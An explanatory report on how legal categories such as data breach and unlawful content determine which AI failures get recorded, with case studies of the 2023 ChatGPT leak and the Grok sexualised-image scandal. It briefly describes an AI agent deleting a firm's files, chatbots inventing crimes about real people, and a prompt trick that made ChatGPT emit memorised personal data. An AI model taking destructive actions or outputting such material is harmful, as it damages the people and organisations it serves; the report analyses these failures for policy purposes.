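# How the legal category assigned to an AI failure shapes which incidents are recorded

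## What an AI incident is and what a reporting law contains

An artificial intelligence (AI) incident is roughly an event in which an AI system causes harm. Governments have begun to write rules for reporting these incidents, mainly for the most serious ones. Many other AI failures reach authorities, if at all, under an older legal category such as a personal data breach, unlawful content, a product defect or a cybersecurity incident. Each category has its own test for what must be reported, and some failures meet none of the tests. Regulators, researchers and companies rely heavily on the resulting records to judge how safe AI systems are.

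*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists among recent harms a system that accidentally deleted all of a company's code. Suppose two firms in the European Union use the same AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, and at each firm it misreads an instruction in the same way and deletes the firm's files. The first firm's files hold customers' names and medical histories. EU law can treat their loss as a personal data breach, and the firm may have three days to tell a regulator. The second firm's files hold only source code, so data protection law doesn't require a report. Unless another law applies, the only record may be an engineer's internal note. Although both failures had the same technical cause, the regulator's filings would include only the first, quite possibly described as lost customer data with no mention of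 an AI agent.

### Incidents, hazards and near misses

The widest useful term is AI failure: any event in which an AI system's behaviour, malfunction or use causes or nearly causes harm, whatever the law calls it. "AI incident" is narrower, and people define it in several ways. The usual reference point comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose definitions many governments borrow. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, set out the OECD's version after a survey of more than 30 frameworks, standards and legal instruments. An AI incident on their definition is an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to any of four harms:

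- (a) injury or harm to the health of a person or group;
- (b) disruption to the running of critical infrastructure;
- (c) human rights violations, or "a breach of obligations under the applicable law" that protects fundamental rights, labour rights or intellectual property;
- (d) damage to the environment, to property or to communities.

This definition covers development, so a company that trains a model on proprietary material may cause an incident before anyone has used the product. It also covers misuse, whether deliberate or not. Perset and Aranda put psychological harm under health, and financial loss and damage to an organisation's reputation under property. They put damage to an individual's reputation, hate speech and disinformation under (c).

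Harm (c), a breach of obligations, exists only where a law has created the obligation, whereas a doctor can establish an injury, and an engineer a power cut, without consulting the law. A leak of personal data, for instance, is not listed separately and qualifies most easily where a data protection law makes it a breach. The same behaviour by the same system may therefore be an AI incident in one country and not in another, although the reference to human rights narrows the gap somewhat. National law affects the other harms as well. Interference with an election falls under (b) in countries that class elections as critical infrastructure and under (d) elsewhere. Because the OECD's definition partly depends on legal categories, it is not a purely factual standard for measuring what each legal category misses.

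Perset and Aranda add two more severe categories. A serious AI incident involves death, serious harm to health or similarly serious forms of the other harms. They aligned this list with the "serious incident" that companies must report under the EU's AI Act. An AI disaster disrupts a community or society so badly that it may be unable to cope. They concede that seriousness depends on context and that each jurisdiction may define it differently. They also allow for several small incidents adding up to a serious one, which is hard to apply in any law that assesses events one at a time.

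An AI hazard, in the same scheme, is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. Hazards include near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. They also include weaknesses in a system's design, training or operating conditions that have not yet produced any event. Wei and Heim instead count near misses as incidents, along with harmful events, and use "hazard" only for the underlying condition of the system. If a permission check had stopped the agent just before it wiped the files, Wei and Heim would classify the event as an incident, while the OECD would classify it as a hazard.

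The definition of an AI incident affects which events are recorded. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compare the main definitions and find that most of those written for policy, including the OECD's, require actual harm, while some public databases also accept potential harm. Two collections can therefore list different numbers of incidents for the same year without either being wrong. Sidhu and colleagues also raise the unsettled question of whether to count one incident or hundreds when one model's fault recurs across many separate deployments.

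### Why records of failures matter

The case for keeping such records relies heavily on the example of aviation. McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI harms, writes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) that aviation owes much of its safety record to analysing and archiving past accidents. The United States also has a voluntary reporting channel, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received over two million reports since 1975, according to Wei and Heim. NASA runs it rather than the aviation regulator, and with some exceptions the regulator cannot use the reports to punish anyone.

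Near misses provide much of the information in reporting systems like this because there are so many of them. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm, and fewer than 1% caused major harm. A law that required reports only of major harm would have collected almost none of those reports. Whether AI failures follow similar proportions is unknown and would be hard to find out at present. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses in AI.

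Aviation's success has also proved hard to copy. American railways set up a similar confidential scheme, again administered by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined. McGregor points out that AI developers who write an honest account of a harm may later have to give it to a plaintiff's lawyer, so the organisations best placed to explain a failure have a motive not to document it. If companies don't report voluntarily, the record depends on what the law can compel them to disclose.

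### The parts of a reporting duty

A reporting duty has seven parts: a trigger, a threshold, someone who must report, someone who receives the report, a deadline, required contents, and a rule on publication or secrecy. Article 33 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), is a short example of how these parts work together.

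The trigger is the legal test an event must meet before any duty arises, and here the event must be a personal data breach. The legal guide *Personal Data Breach (Data Breach)* summarises the GDPR's definition as a breach of security leading to the destruction, loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to them. The test is the same whether a careless employee, a burglar or an AI agent was responsible.

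A threshold then exempts less serious cases. Under Article 33, an organisation need not notify a breach that is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk, and the organisation initially assesses that risk itself. Wei and Heim warn that a low threshold can overwhelm the authority with useless reports, while a vague one makes it easier for companies to avoid reporting. They cite research on American state laws that exempted encrypted data from breach notification. Under these laws, companies did not report even thefts in which the encryption key was taken with the data. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed the loophole.

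The law must also specify who has to report. The GDPR places the duty on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the personal data. A processor, which handles data on the controller's behalf, has to alert the controller rather than the authority. This division is harder to apply to AI because the provider that develops a system and the deployer that uses it are often different companies. A deployer may see a harm but not understand the fault behind it, and the provider that could explain the fault may never hear about the harm. Victims and users often know things that neither company does, but they seldom tell the government. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, consumers with a product problem told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% of the time and a government agency only 10% of the time. Partly for this reason,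 *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, recommends supplementing mandatory reporting with voluntary reporting and with "citizen reporting" by the public, journalists and watchdogs.

Reports under Article 33 go to the national data protection authority, which is a regulator. Wei and Heim find that mandatory reports usually go to regulators because the aim is to hold companies to account, but that bodies without the power to punish tend to receive more candid reports and are better at supporting learning. Few systems achieve both accountability and learning.

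Article 33 requires the controller to report a breach without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. An organisation that monitors its systems badly can therefore report a breach years after it happened and still be on time. A controller that takes longer than 72 hours must give reasons for the delay. Information may be supplied in phases, which matters for AI because a firm may know within three days which files a model deleted but not why it deleted them.

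The 72-hour rule may change. In October 2026, the Council of the EU announced that member states had agreed a position on simpler data protection and cyber reporting rules (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). The Spanish news site DiarioSabemos reports that the position would lengthen deadlines and revisit which breaches organisations must notify, but stresses that no obligation has changed yet (*Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD*, 2026). The text now goes into negotiations between the EU institutions (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*).

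The contents a law requires in a filing determine what people can later learn from it. A notification under Article 33 must at least describe the nature of the breach, its likely consequences and the measures taken or proposed, and must name a contact point. It must also give the approximate numbers of people and records where possible. It does not have to state whether an AI system was involved. A controller may mention one when describing what happened, but an authority looking for every AI-related breach would have to search free text and could miss some.

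*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out a template designed for AI, with 29 criteria chosen from 88 candidates. Seven are mandatory, including severity, type of harm and how the AI system relates to the incident. The options for that relationship include direct cause, human error and "failure to comply with legal frameworks". The system's name and version are optional, so a complete report need not identify the product that failed.

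The last part of a reporting law is its rule on whether reports are published or kept secret. Article 33 makes no provision for publishing notifications. It does require the controller to document every personal data breach, including those below the notification threshold, so that the authority can check compliance. The organisation therefore holds the fullest list of its breaches, while the authority is notified of only some of them and the public may see very little.

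### Three kinds of record

Some incident records are confidential filings to an authority, made by people with direct knowledge of the event. These filings can contain details that no journalist would obtain. Outsiders generally see only what the authority releases, often as totals, and cannot check how it classified the cases.

Published official data include recall notices, court rulings and regulators' decisions. The OECD's product recall portal, which Perset and colleagues used as a model for their template, collects public notices from 47 jurisdictions and lists the product, the hazard and the possible injuries for each. Such data appear only after a company or a public body has acted, and they describe the event in the terms of the law under which it acted.

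Incident collections built from news reports, including the best-known databases, need no legal trigger. The OECD runs one, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, and explains on its page *AI Incidents* that it started with press reports because many other incidents never become public. In its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it accepts that the entries are probably only a subset of incidents worldwide, and it plans to add court rulings and supervisory decisions. Editors' views of what is newsworthy partly determine which incidents are recorded, as a threshold does in law, and those views change over time. The OECD's own analysis, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026), sorts the coverage into 14 themes and finds that the shares of some have fallen relative to others. Press coverage alone cannot show whether a theme's share fell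 because the harm became rarer, because other harms grew faster, or because reporters lost interest.

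## Failures treated as personal data breaches

Breach notification is one of the few reporting duties that already covers AI failures in almost every industry, because nearly every organisation holds information about people. Under the GDPR, four tests, applied in order, determine whether an organisation must report a failure.

### The four tests

An AI failure counts as a personal data breach under Article 4(12) of the GDPR only if it involves a breach of security, so misuse of data alone is not enough. A company that uses personal data unlawfully, but as it planned, violates the GDPR without suffering a breach. For instance, a hiring model that marks down older applicants may be running as its operators set it up, in which case the marking down is not a personal data breach.

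The data must also be personal, meaning that they relate to an identified or identifiable person. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed narrowing this definition in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. Data would not necessarily count as personal just because someone could use them to identify an individual. This change would reduce the number of reportable breaches even if Article 33 stayed the same. White reports that the member states have resisted it.

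Under Article 33, the controller must notify the authority if the risk passes a certain threshold. If the risk is high, Article 34 requires the controller to tell the people affected as well, unless an exception applies, such as when encryption makes the data unreadable. The controller often has to judge the risk while it still knows little about what happened.

Finally, the controller must work out whether the 72 hours have begun. Under guidelines from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, a controller is "aware" once it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. Reaching that certainty can be harder with a chatbot than with a stolen laptop. If a user sees a stranger's name and address in a reply, the controller has to find out whether they are somebody's real data or text the model made up.

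American breach laws are mostly state laws, and they tend to be narrower than EU law. They typically cover only listed kinds of data, such as a name together with a social security number, or a card number together with the code needed to use it. A leak of email addresses and chat titles could easily be a personal data breach in the EU without being reportable in the United States. However, some states are more open about the reports they receive. California's attorney general publishes the notices that companies submit when a breach affects more than 500 residents, whereas EU authorities normally don't publish Article 33 notifications.

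The Digital Omnibus would also change the EU's risk test and deadline for reporting breaches. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* summarises the proposal as a 96-hour deadline, a threshold focused on higher-risk incidents and a common reporting template. According to TrustArc's *EU Digital Omnibus proposal 2025*, a compliance company's guide, companies would have to notify the authority only of breaches that pose a high risk, the standard that now applies to telling individuals.

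These changes are not yet law. In August 2026, the proposal was awaiting a committee decision in Parliament and the 72-hour rule still applied, according to Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline* (2026). The Council of the EU has settled its position, but according to White, negotiations cannot start until Parliament has settled its own. The slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus* list a joint opinion of February 2026 in which the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, supported the changes to breach notification but opposed the narrower definition of personal data.

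### The ChatGPT leak of March 2023

On 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's conversations in their chat history. The fault was in ordinary software around the model. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* explains that the company kept user information in a cache, a fast temporary store, and reached it through a shared pool of connections. Each connection had one queue for requests and another for replies. If the server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the reply, the reply stayed in the queue, and the next request on that connection could receive it. This mismatch usually caused an error. Occasionally the leftover reply was of the type the next request expected, and ChatGPT showed one user's data to another. The bug was in an open-source library, but a change OpenAI made to its server at 1 a.m. Pacific time caused a spike in cancelled requests.

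The leak exposed chat titles and possibly the first messages of new conversations. It may also have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window, including names, email and payment addresses, card expiry dates and the last four digits of card numbers. OpenAI believed that very few people's details had reached someone else, because a subscriber had to open a misdirected confirmation email or a particular account page during those hours. It added that the same thing might have happened before 20 March, although it had confirmed no such case.

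The reporting history comes mainly from *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), a decision by Italy's data protection authority, the Garante. OpenAI learned of the problem from a user at 7:50 a.m., almost seven hours after it began, and fixed it the same day. On 23 March, within the 72-hour limit, it notified the Irish data protection authority. On 24 March it published an account and wrote to the users who might be affected. The Irish notification gave the number of people by country, including 440 in Italy, and OpenAI said it had assumed the Irish authority would share the information with the other authorities. The Garante received no notification and opened its investigation after reading press reports.

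OpenAI chose Ireland on the basis of the GDPR's one-stop shop, under which a company with a base in the EU deals with a single lead authority for its cross-border processing. OpenAI was setting up an Irish subsidiary when the leak happened, but did not formally create it until a few days later. The Garante therefore held that the one-stop shop did not yet apply and that OpenAI should have notified every EU authority whose residents were involved.

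The Garante and OpenAI also disagreed about the risk. When it brought its charges, the Garante argued that OpenAI had in effect admitted the risk was high by writing to users, since Article 34 requires such messages only when the risk is high. OpenAI replied that the risk was not high and that it had written voluntarily. The Garante did not repeat the argument in its final finding on the breach. Treating a voluntary warning as an admission would give companies a reason not to warn users.

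By then the leak was a small part of a larger case. Ten days after the leak, the Garante had issued an emergency order temporarily restricting OpenAI's processing of data about people in Italy, and its inquiry grew to cover the legal basis for training, the privacy policy and the lack of age checks. The Garante eventually fined OpenAI €15 million. Only €320,000 of that, about 2%, was for the missing notification, which the Garante rated as a minor infringement because few people were affected, the data were not sensitive, OpenAI acted quickly and it had at least notified somebody. Another €9 million was for failures on transparency, legal basis and age checks, and €5.68 million was for not carrying out a public information campaign as ordered.

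On 18 March 2026 the Rome court annulled the whole decision, including the fine (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). OpenAI had raised ten objections, and the court accepted the first, that the Garante no longer had jurisdiction. The Irish authority had become OpenAI's lead authority on 15 February 2024, while the Italian case was still open. Under a 2019 EDPB opinion, a pending case moves to the lead authority when a company establishes itself in the EU. The Garante argued that this applied only to continuing infringements, and that the failure to notify had been complete since 23 March 2023. The judge found no legal basis for this distinction and relied instead on the fact that the Garante had not yet reached a final decision when the Irish authority took over.

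The court did not consider the other nine objections, one of which concerned Article 33. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* reports that, according to legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga, the court never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR. So there is no standing Italian ruling that OpenAI either broke or followed the notification rule. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that the Garante had removed its decision from its website before the judgment. Copies survive elsewhere, but the Garante had redacted five points of OpenAI's defence on the breach.

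South Korea reached a different result on the same facts. The Asia Business Daily's *User Personal Information Leak* reports that the country's Personal Information Protection Commission began investigating after OpenAI's public notice and press coverage. The commission counted 687 Korean users among those exposed. It concluded that OpenAI had not neglected the protective measures generally expected of a company, so it imposed no penalty for poor security. But it fined OpenAI 3.6 million won, a little under $3,000, for not reporting the leak within 24 hours of learning of it, as Korean law then required. That fine came to less than €4 for each affected user, compared with about €730 for the Italian non-notification penalty, which the court later annulled.

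The OECD incident monitor's entry on the Korean fine, *OpenAI Fined for ChatGPT Data Breach Exposing South Korean Users' Personal Information* (2023), classes the event as an incident because a malfunction in an AI system led to violations of human rights and data protection law. However, the language model itself worked as usual. The same bug could have affected an online shop that used the same software library, and it would not have been called an AI incident there.

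The leak was also close to falling outside the law. In California, OpenAI's home state, the last four digits of a card number probably do not meet the statutory definition of personal information. If the Omnibus threshold had been in force, OpenAI would not have had to notify even the Irish authority, because it had judged that the risk was not high.

### Staff who put personal data into chatbots

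A more common kind of breach occurs when employees enter personal data into AI chatbots, without any technical fault. In August 2024 the Dutch data protection authority warned that it had received several notifications of such breaches. In one, a worker at a general practice had typed in patients' medical details. In another, a telecom employee had uploaded a file of customers' addresses. The chatbot's provider may store what users enter, so the information had gone to a company that had no right to it.

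The Dutch data protection authority considers it a data breach when an employee enters personal data into a chatbot against the employer's rules. If the employer's policy allows it, there is no breach, although the practice is often unlawful for other reasons. If employees at two clinics entered identical patient files into the same chatbot, and only one clinic had forbidden it, only that clinic would have a breach to report. The authority's records will therefore tend to over-represent organisations that have rules about AI and enforce them.

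In an Australian case, a breach report led to a fuller account of an AI failure. A child protection worker in the state of Victoria used ChatGPT to help write a court report about a child at risk. The worker's department told the state's information commissioner, who published an investigation in September 2024. The commissioner found failings in data security, because the worker had disclosed sensitive information to OpenAI, and in data quality, because the court report contained errors that played down the danger to the child. The errors were arguably the graver harm, but the disclosure was what made the matter a privacy incident. If the worker had used a system inside the department's own network, the commissioner might never have learned of the same errors.

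### False statements, biased decisions and memorised data

When a chatbot invents something about a real person, European regulators deal with it under the GDPR's accuracy principle, Article 5(1)(d). They do not treat it as a personal data breach because there has been no security failure and the model has not altered a stored record. The accuracy principle includes no duty to notify anyone, so regulators depend on the person to notice and complain.

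The Vienna-based privacy group noyb has brought two such complaints against OpenAI. The first, filed in Austria in April 2024, concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong. The second, filed in Norway in March 2025, was on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, an ordinary citizen whom ChatGPT had falsely described as convicted of murdering two of his children. The invented story included his real home town and number of children. The law did not require OpenAI to report this story, but it did require the company to report the exposure of the last four digits of users' card numbers, which most people would surely prefer to being falsely called a murderer.

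The Italian case followed the same division. The Garante had listed false information about people among its concerns from the start, and in April 2023 it ordered OpenAI to let them have errors corrected, or their data erased if correction was technically impossible. OpenAI told the authority that it corrected such errors through further training where it could, and otherwise filtered the person's information out of the model's replies. Filtering stops the false statement but doesn't show how often the model had made it or to whom. The Garante then passed the question of accuracy to the Irish authority, so its €15 million decision made no finding on inaccuracy, the only failure in the case that came from the model itself.

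Biased decisions are not recorded as personal data breaches either, for a similar reason. In 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax administration for unlawful and discriminatory processing, because its risk-scoring model for childcare benefits considered applicants' nationality. Some families suffered severe consequences, but there was no breach to notify because the administration had processed the data deliberately and nobody had broken into its systems.

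It is less clear how to treat models that reproduce their training data. In 2023 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues told ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever, and it eventually output passages it had memorised, including real people's contact details. The dispute is partly about whether a model contains personal data. OpenAI told the Garante that its model is not a database, and that personal data should count as "dematerialised" once training has converted them into tokens, the numbered fragments of text that a model processes. Hamburg's data protection authority took a similar view in 2024, but the EDPB concluded in December 2024 that authorities must assess case by case whether a model is anonymous.

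Even if a model contains personal data, Article 4(12) requires a breach of security. Getting round a model's safeguards to extract a private record resembles an intrusion, but the definition fits less easily when the model outputs the same record in answer to an innocent question. Companies can also argue that they have disclosed nothing new. OpenAI, for example, told the Garante that over 99% of its pre-training data came from public sources. This is not a complete answer, because the GDPR also protects published personal data and a chatbot can bring together details that were previously scattered. But it gives a company that discovers memorised data in its model a respectable argument for not reporting it.

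### How complete the breach records are

Filings cannot show how many reportable breaches organisations fail to report. The Italian and Korean regulators both learned of the ChatGPT leak from public sources rather than from a timely filing. They might have had no record of a leak caused by the same bug at a less famous company that published no blog post about it.

A company that reports a breach may still fail to report its full extent on time. In a 2026 case involving ordinary hacking, Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) found that the retailer GS Retail had reported a data breach but missed the deadline for reporting a further leak that affected 1,599 people.

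*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) uses public reports rather than regulators' files. It classifies 202 AI privacy and ethical incidents from 2023 and 2024, taken from the crowdsourced AIAAIC collection, by cause, by who was responsible and by who disclosed them. AI developers and the organisations using their systems disclosed few of the incidents, and few led to legal action or corrective measures. This is decent evidence that companies seldom publicise their own AI failures. It is weaker evidence that they break notification laws, because a company that notified a regulator confidentially but disclosed nothing publicly would look the same in this sample as one that told nobody. According to the paper, incidents known only inside organisations are also missing or under-represented, so the sample cannot be used to calculate a rate of non-reporting.

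National totals are also hard to interpret. The law firm DLA Piper, which compiles notification counts from European authorities each year, has repeatedly found far more notifications per head in the Netherlands than in Greece. Differences in reporting probably explain this gap better than poor Dutch security does. The Netherlands had a general duty to notify breaches from 2016, two years before the GDPR applied, so Dutch organisations had more practice. Controllers are also more likely to report a doubtful case if they expect the regulator to punish them for not reporting than if they expect it never to find out.

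The GDPR's one-stop shop also distorts national breach totals, because a multinational with a European headquarters notifies its lead authority regardless of where the affected people live. If OpenAI had already been established in Ireland in March 2023, its single filing there would have been correct, and the 440 Italians affected would have appeared in the Irish count.

Changes in the law make breach records difficult to compare over time, even within one country. By the time of the GS Retail case, the PIPC was applying a 72-hour limit, so a company that took two days to report would have broken the Korean rule in 2023 but complied with it in 2026. The Omnibus could have a much larger effect in the EU. If only high-risk breaches remain reportable, notifications will probably fall whether or not security improves, with the largest drop in countries where controllers now report minor breaches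 as a precaution.

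## Failures treated as unlawful content

Most countries ban sharing child sexual abuse material, and a growing number also ban sharing intimate images of adults without their consent. When an AI system produces such an image, the law mostly treats it like a photograph. Content law applies to individual items, such as an image, post, video or advertisement. Somebody decides whether the item is unlawful, and if it is, the platform has to take it down. The US Take It Down Act of 2025, for example, gives a platform 48 hours to remove an intimate image, real or computer-generated, once the person shown in it asks.

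Nobody applying that rule needs to know which model made the image, what the user typed or why the safeguards failed to block it. A removal decision only has to describe the item, unlike a GDPR breach notification, which at least describes an event. The UK's Online Safety Act works similarly. According to *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms*, a guide by the law firm Katten, the same rules apply to a harmful image on social media whether a person or an AI system created it.

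European and British laws also require platforms to assess the risks of their services as a whole. A fault in an AI system is more likely to appear in those assessments than in removal decisions.

### Records of items and records of systems

When an online platform removes or restricts an item in the EU, the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires it to send the affected user a statement of reasons and file a copy in a public database that the European Commission runs. Platforms have filed billions of these statements, but they file none for items they leave up. Each statement records the legal or contractual ground for the decision, and whether software detected the item or made the decision. A researcher who searches the database for automation will therefore mostly find the platforms' own moderation tools. A platform can label an item as synthetic media, but the form has no field for the model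 that made it, so the database doesn't show when many fakes came from the same faulty model.

The DSA's system-level record is the risk assessment. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the serious risks of their services every year, and again before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. They send their reports to the Commission and later publish a version. A series of reports can become evidence against the company that wrote them. Officials noted in the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) that the risk from scam advertisements, some of which used AI-generated celebrities, had stayed largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual reports. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* is about the "rabbit hole"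 effect of TikTok's recommendation software, which can do harm even if every video is legal.

Britain also requires risk assessments, but a company only has to submit one if Ofcom, the communications regulator, formally asks for it. In January 2026 a member of the public asked whether the social network X had submitted its assessment. In its reply, *Freedom of Information request* (2026), Ofcom confirmed that it held the information but declined to release it. The Communications Act 2003 forbids Ofcom to disclose what it learns about a business through this regulatory work unless the business consents or a legal exception applies, and Ofcom doesn't have to weigh the public interest when it withholds such information.

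The United States has the closest thing to an incident report. Federal law requires online companies to report suspected child sexual abuse material, online enticement and child sex trafficking once they become aware of them, but doesn't require companies to search for them. The reports go to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that passes them on to the police. NCMEC received 21.3 million reports in 2025, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Just over 300 companies filed reports, and five of them accounted for more than 75% of the company reports. The purpose of a report is to find an offender or a child, so a useful one identifies the user, the file and a likely location, but the public sees only totals.

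### The Grok images

According to The Independent, X released a feature on 29 December 2025 that let users alter photographs of real people with Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. With a short text instruction, users could have Grok remove someone's clothes or put the person in a sexual pose. Most of the targets were women and some were children. X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical restrictions on undressing people on 14 January.

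The best-known estimate of scale comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok generated between 29 December and 9 January. With AI assistance, it classed 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Scaled up, that is about 3 million images, and CCDH estimated that 23,000 of these showed children. The New York Times (2026) made a separate, deliberately conservative estimate of at least 1.8 million, or 41% of posts. The two figures are compatible because the newspaper counted only images of women and covered nine days instead of eleven.

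The estimate for children is the less certain of the two. It is based on only about 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could move it by roughly a fifth in either direction, and a classifier that misjudges ages could move it further. Neither organisation's total is a count of unlawful images, because whether a sexualised picture of an adult is illegal depends on how explicit it is, whether it shows a real person and whether that person consented. Later accounts tend to omit these qualifications. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, refers to "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material, which presents an estimate as a minimum and replaces a descriptive label with a legal one. Even if the true totals were half as large, this would still be one of the largest AI failures on record by number of harmful outputs.

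### The cases against X and xAI

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a case under the Online Safety Act on 12 January. It is examining whether X properly assessed the risk of illegal content, took proportionate steps to prevent it and removed it quickly. It could fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

The case covers X but not the creation of illegal images in the standalone Grok app. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that the Act's illegal-content duties apply to material that users share with one another or find through search. They do not cover an image that a chatbot makes in a private exchange without searching the internet. A separate rule requires the service to check users' ages if the image is pornographic. If the same model produced the same image from the same instruction in both places, Ofcom could therefore pursue it on X but not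 in the app. Engadget reported that the app still undressed real people in images after X had restricted the feature.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, did not face this limit, because photographs of identifiable people are personal data wherever the software runs. On 3 February it opened its own investigation into X and xAI, covering how xAI developed Grok and how the companies deployed it.

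On 14 October, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), Ofcom narrowed its case to illegal content and set aside the duties to protect children from harmful content without making findings on them. It had already found a fault in X's age checks for pornography, unrelated to the reports about Grok, and X had fixed it. Ofcom had not yet issued a provisional decision. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) describes the case as entering the phase in which Ofcom decides whether X met its duties.

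The European Commission's DSA case, opened on 26 January, was still pending in early December. It concerns whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform. Vergnolle's reading of X's risk reports suggests that the Commission has substantial evidence. None of X's three annual reports assessed Grok, and X had rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. Vergnolle argues that Grok belonged in the reports because it was either part of X's service or a related system. X could contest that, and the Commission has not yet ruled on it. If a platform can decide for itself which AI features its risk assessment covers, the system-level record may omit the AI system that fails.

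In France the matter is criminal. Police searched X's Paris office on 3 February in an inquiry that also covers Holocaust denial by Grok and the promotion of far-right material, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026). Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) reports that investigating judges took over in May, after Musk failed to appear for questioning. The prosecutor has asked the judges to place Musk, X's former chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation.

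Canada's privacy commissioner moved faster, opening complaints on 15 January and publishing findings on 11 June in *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.'s and X.AI LLC's compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). The findings are based on PIPEDA, the country's private-sector privacy law. BetaKit's *Elon Musk's X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes* reports that the commissioner found a violation, that the companies had launched the tool without proper safeguards, and that xAI accepted some of the recommendations. The commissioner cannot impose fines or order compliance, and used the case to ask for both powers.

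In the UK, the Labour MP Jess Asato has asked the High Court to order xAI to build permanent safeguards into Grok, according to Stanciuc's *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (2026). On 23 November, Virginia and Oregon sued X Corp. and SpaceX, which had bought xAI in February. The states allege that the defendants deliberately kept Grok's safeguards weak to attract users to a lagging product, according to Le Fil IA's *Des États américains poursuivent SpaceX en justice à propos des deepfakes* (2026), an AI-written summary of a WIRED story.

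### Whether anyone had to report first

No content law in these cases required X or xAI to tell a regulator that Grok had begun to digitally undress people in images on a large scale. The press and the targets made this public.

The nearest thing to a required incident report was the DSA's risk report, but that was due before the launch. The European Commission is investigating whether X submitted one before it deployed Grok's features (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Ofcom is investigating whether X updated its own risk assessment before making significant changes (SCL, *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery*, 2026). Both duties concern the risks a company expects, and neither requires it to report a failure it didn't foresee. China's rules, however, require providers of generative AI to report unlawful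 output to the authorities.

Some duties applied to individual images. The DSA requires hosting companies to alert the police when they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, which can include child abuse. In the US, xAI had to report any suspected child sexual abuse material it became aware of. By CCDH's figures, however, images of children made up less than 1% of the sexualised images. Federal law did not require a CyberTipline report for the rest, most of which showed women. The companies also had no personal data breach to report, because nobody had breached their security.

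Even the reports that xAI did file may have been of little use. NCMEC lists X.AI among twelve companies that made at least 100 reports in 2025 and, in more than half of them, gave too little information to show where the offence took place. According to Le Fil IA, the Virginia and Oregon lawsuits allege that xAI sent tens of thousands of incomplete reports and that NCMEC could not act in 90% of cases. NCMEC says that xAI's reporting improved significantly in early 2026.

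### What NCMEC's AI figures count

NCMEC also publishes the most frequently cited figures on AI-generated abuse material. Reports with a link to generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025, a 22-fold increase in the last year. Because these figures count reports with any link to generative AI, the increase does not by itself show that AI systems produced many more such images.

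Most of that increase came from Amazon AI Services, which filed more than 1.1 million of the 1.5 million reports after scanning material it had gathered to train its models. In The Star's *Amazon found 'high volume' of child sex abuse material* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg story, a spokesperson attributes about 99.97% of Amazon's reports to training data from outside the company. Amazon compared digital fingerprints of the files with those of known abuse images. It set the matching threshold low to avoid missing anything, and says this produced a high percentage of false positives. None of the reports concerned AI-generated material, and many may not have concerned abuse material.

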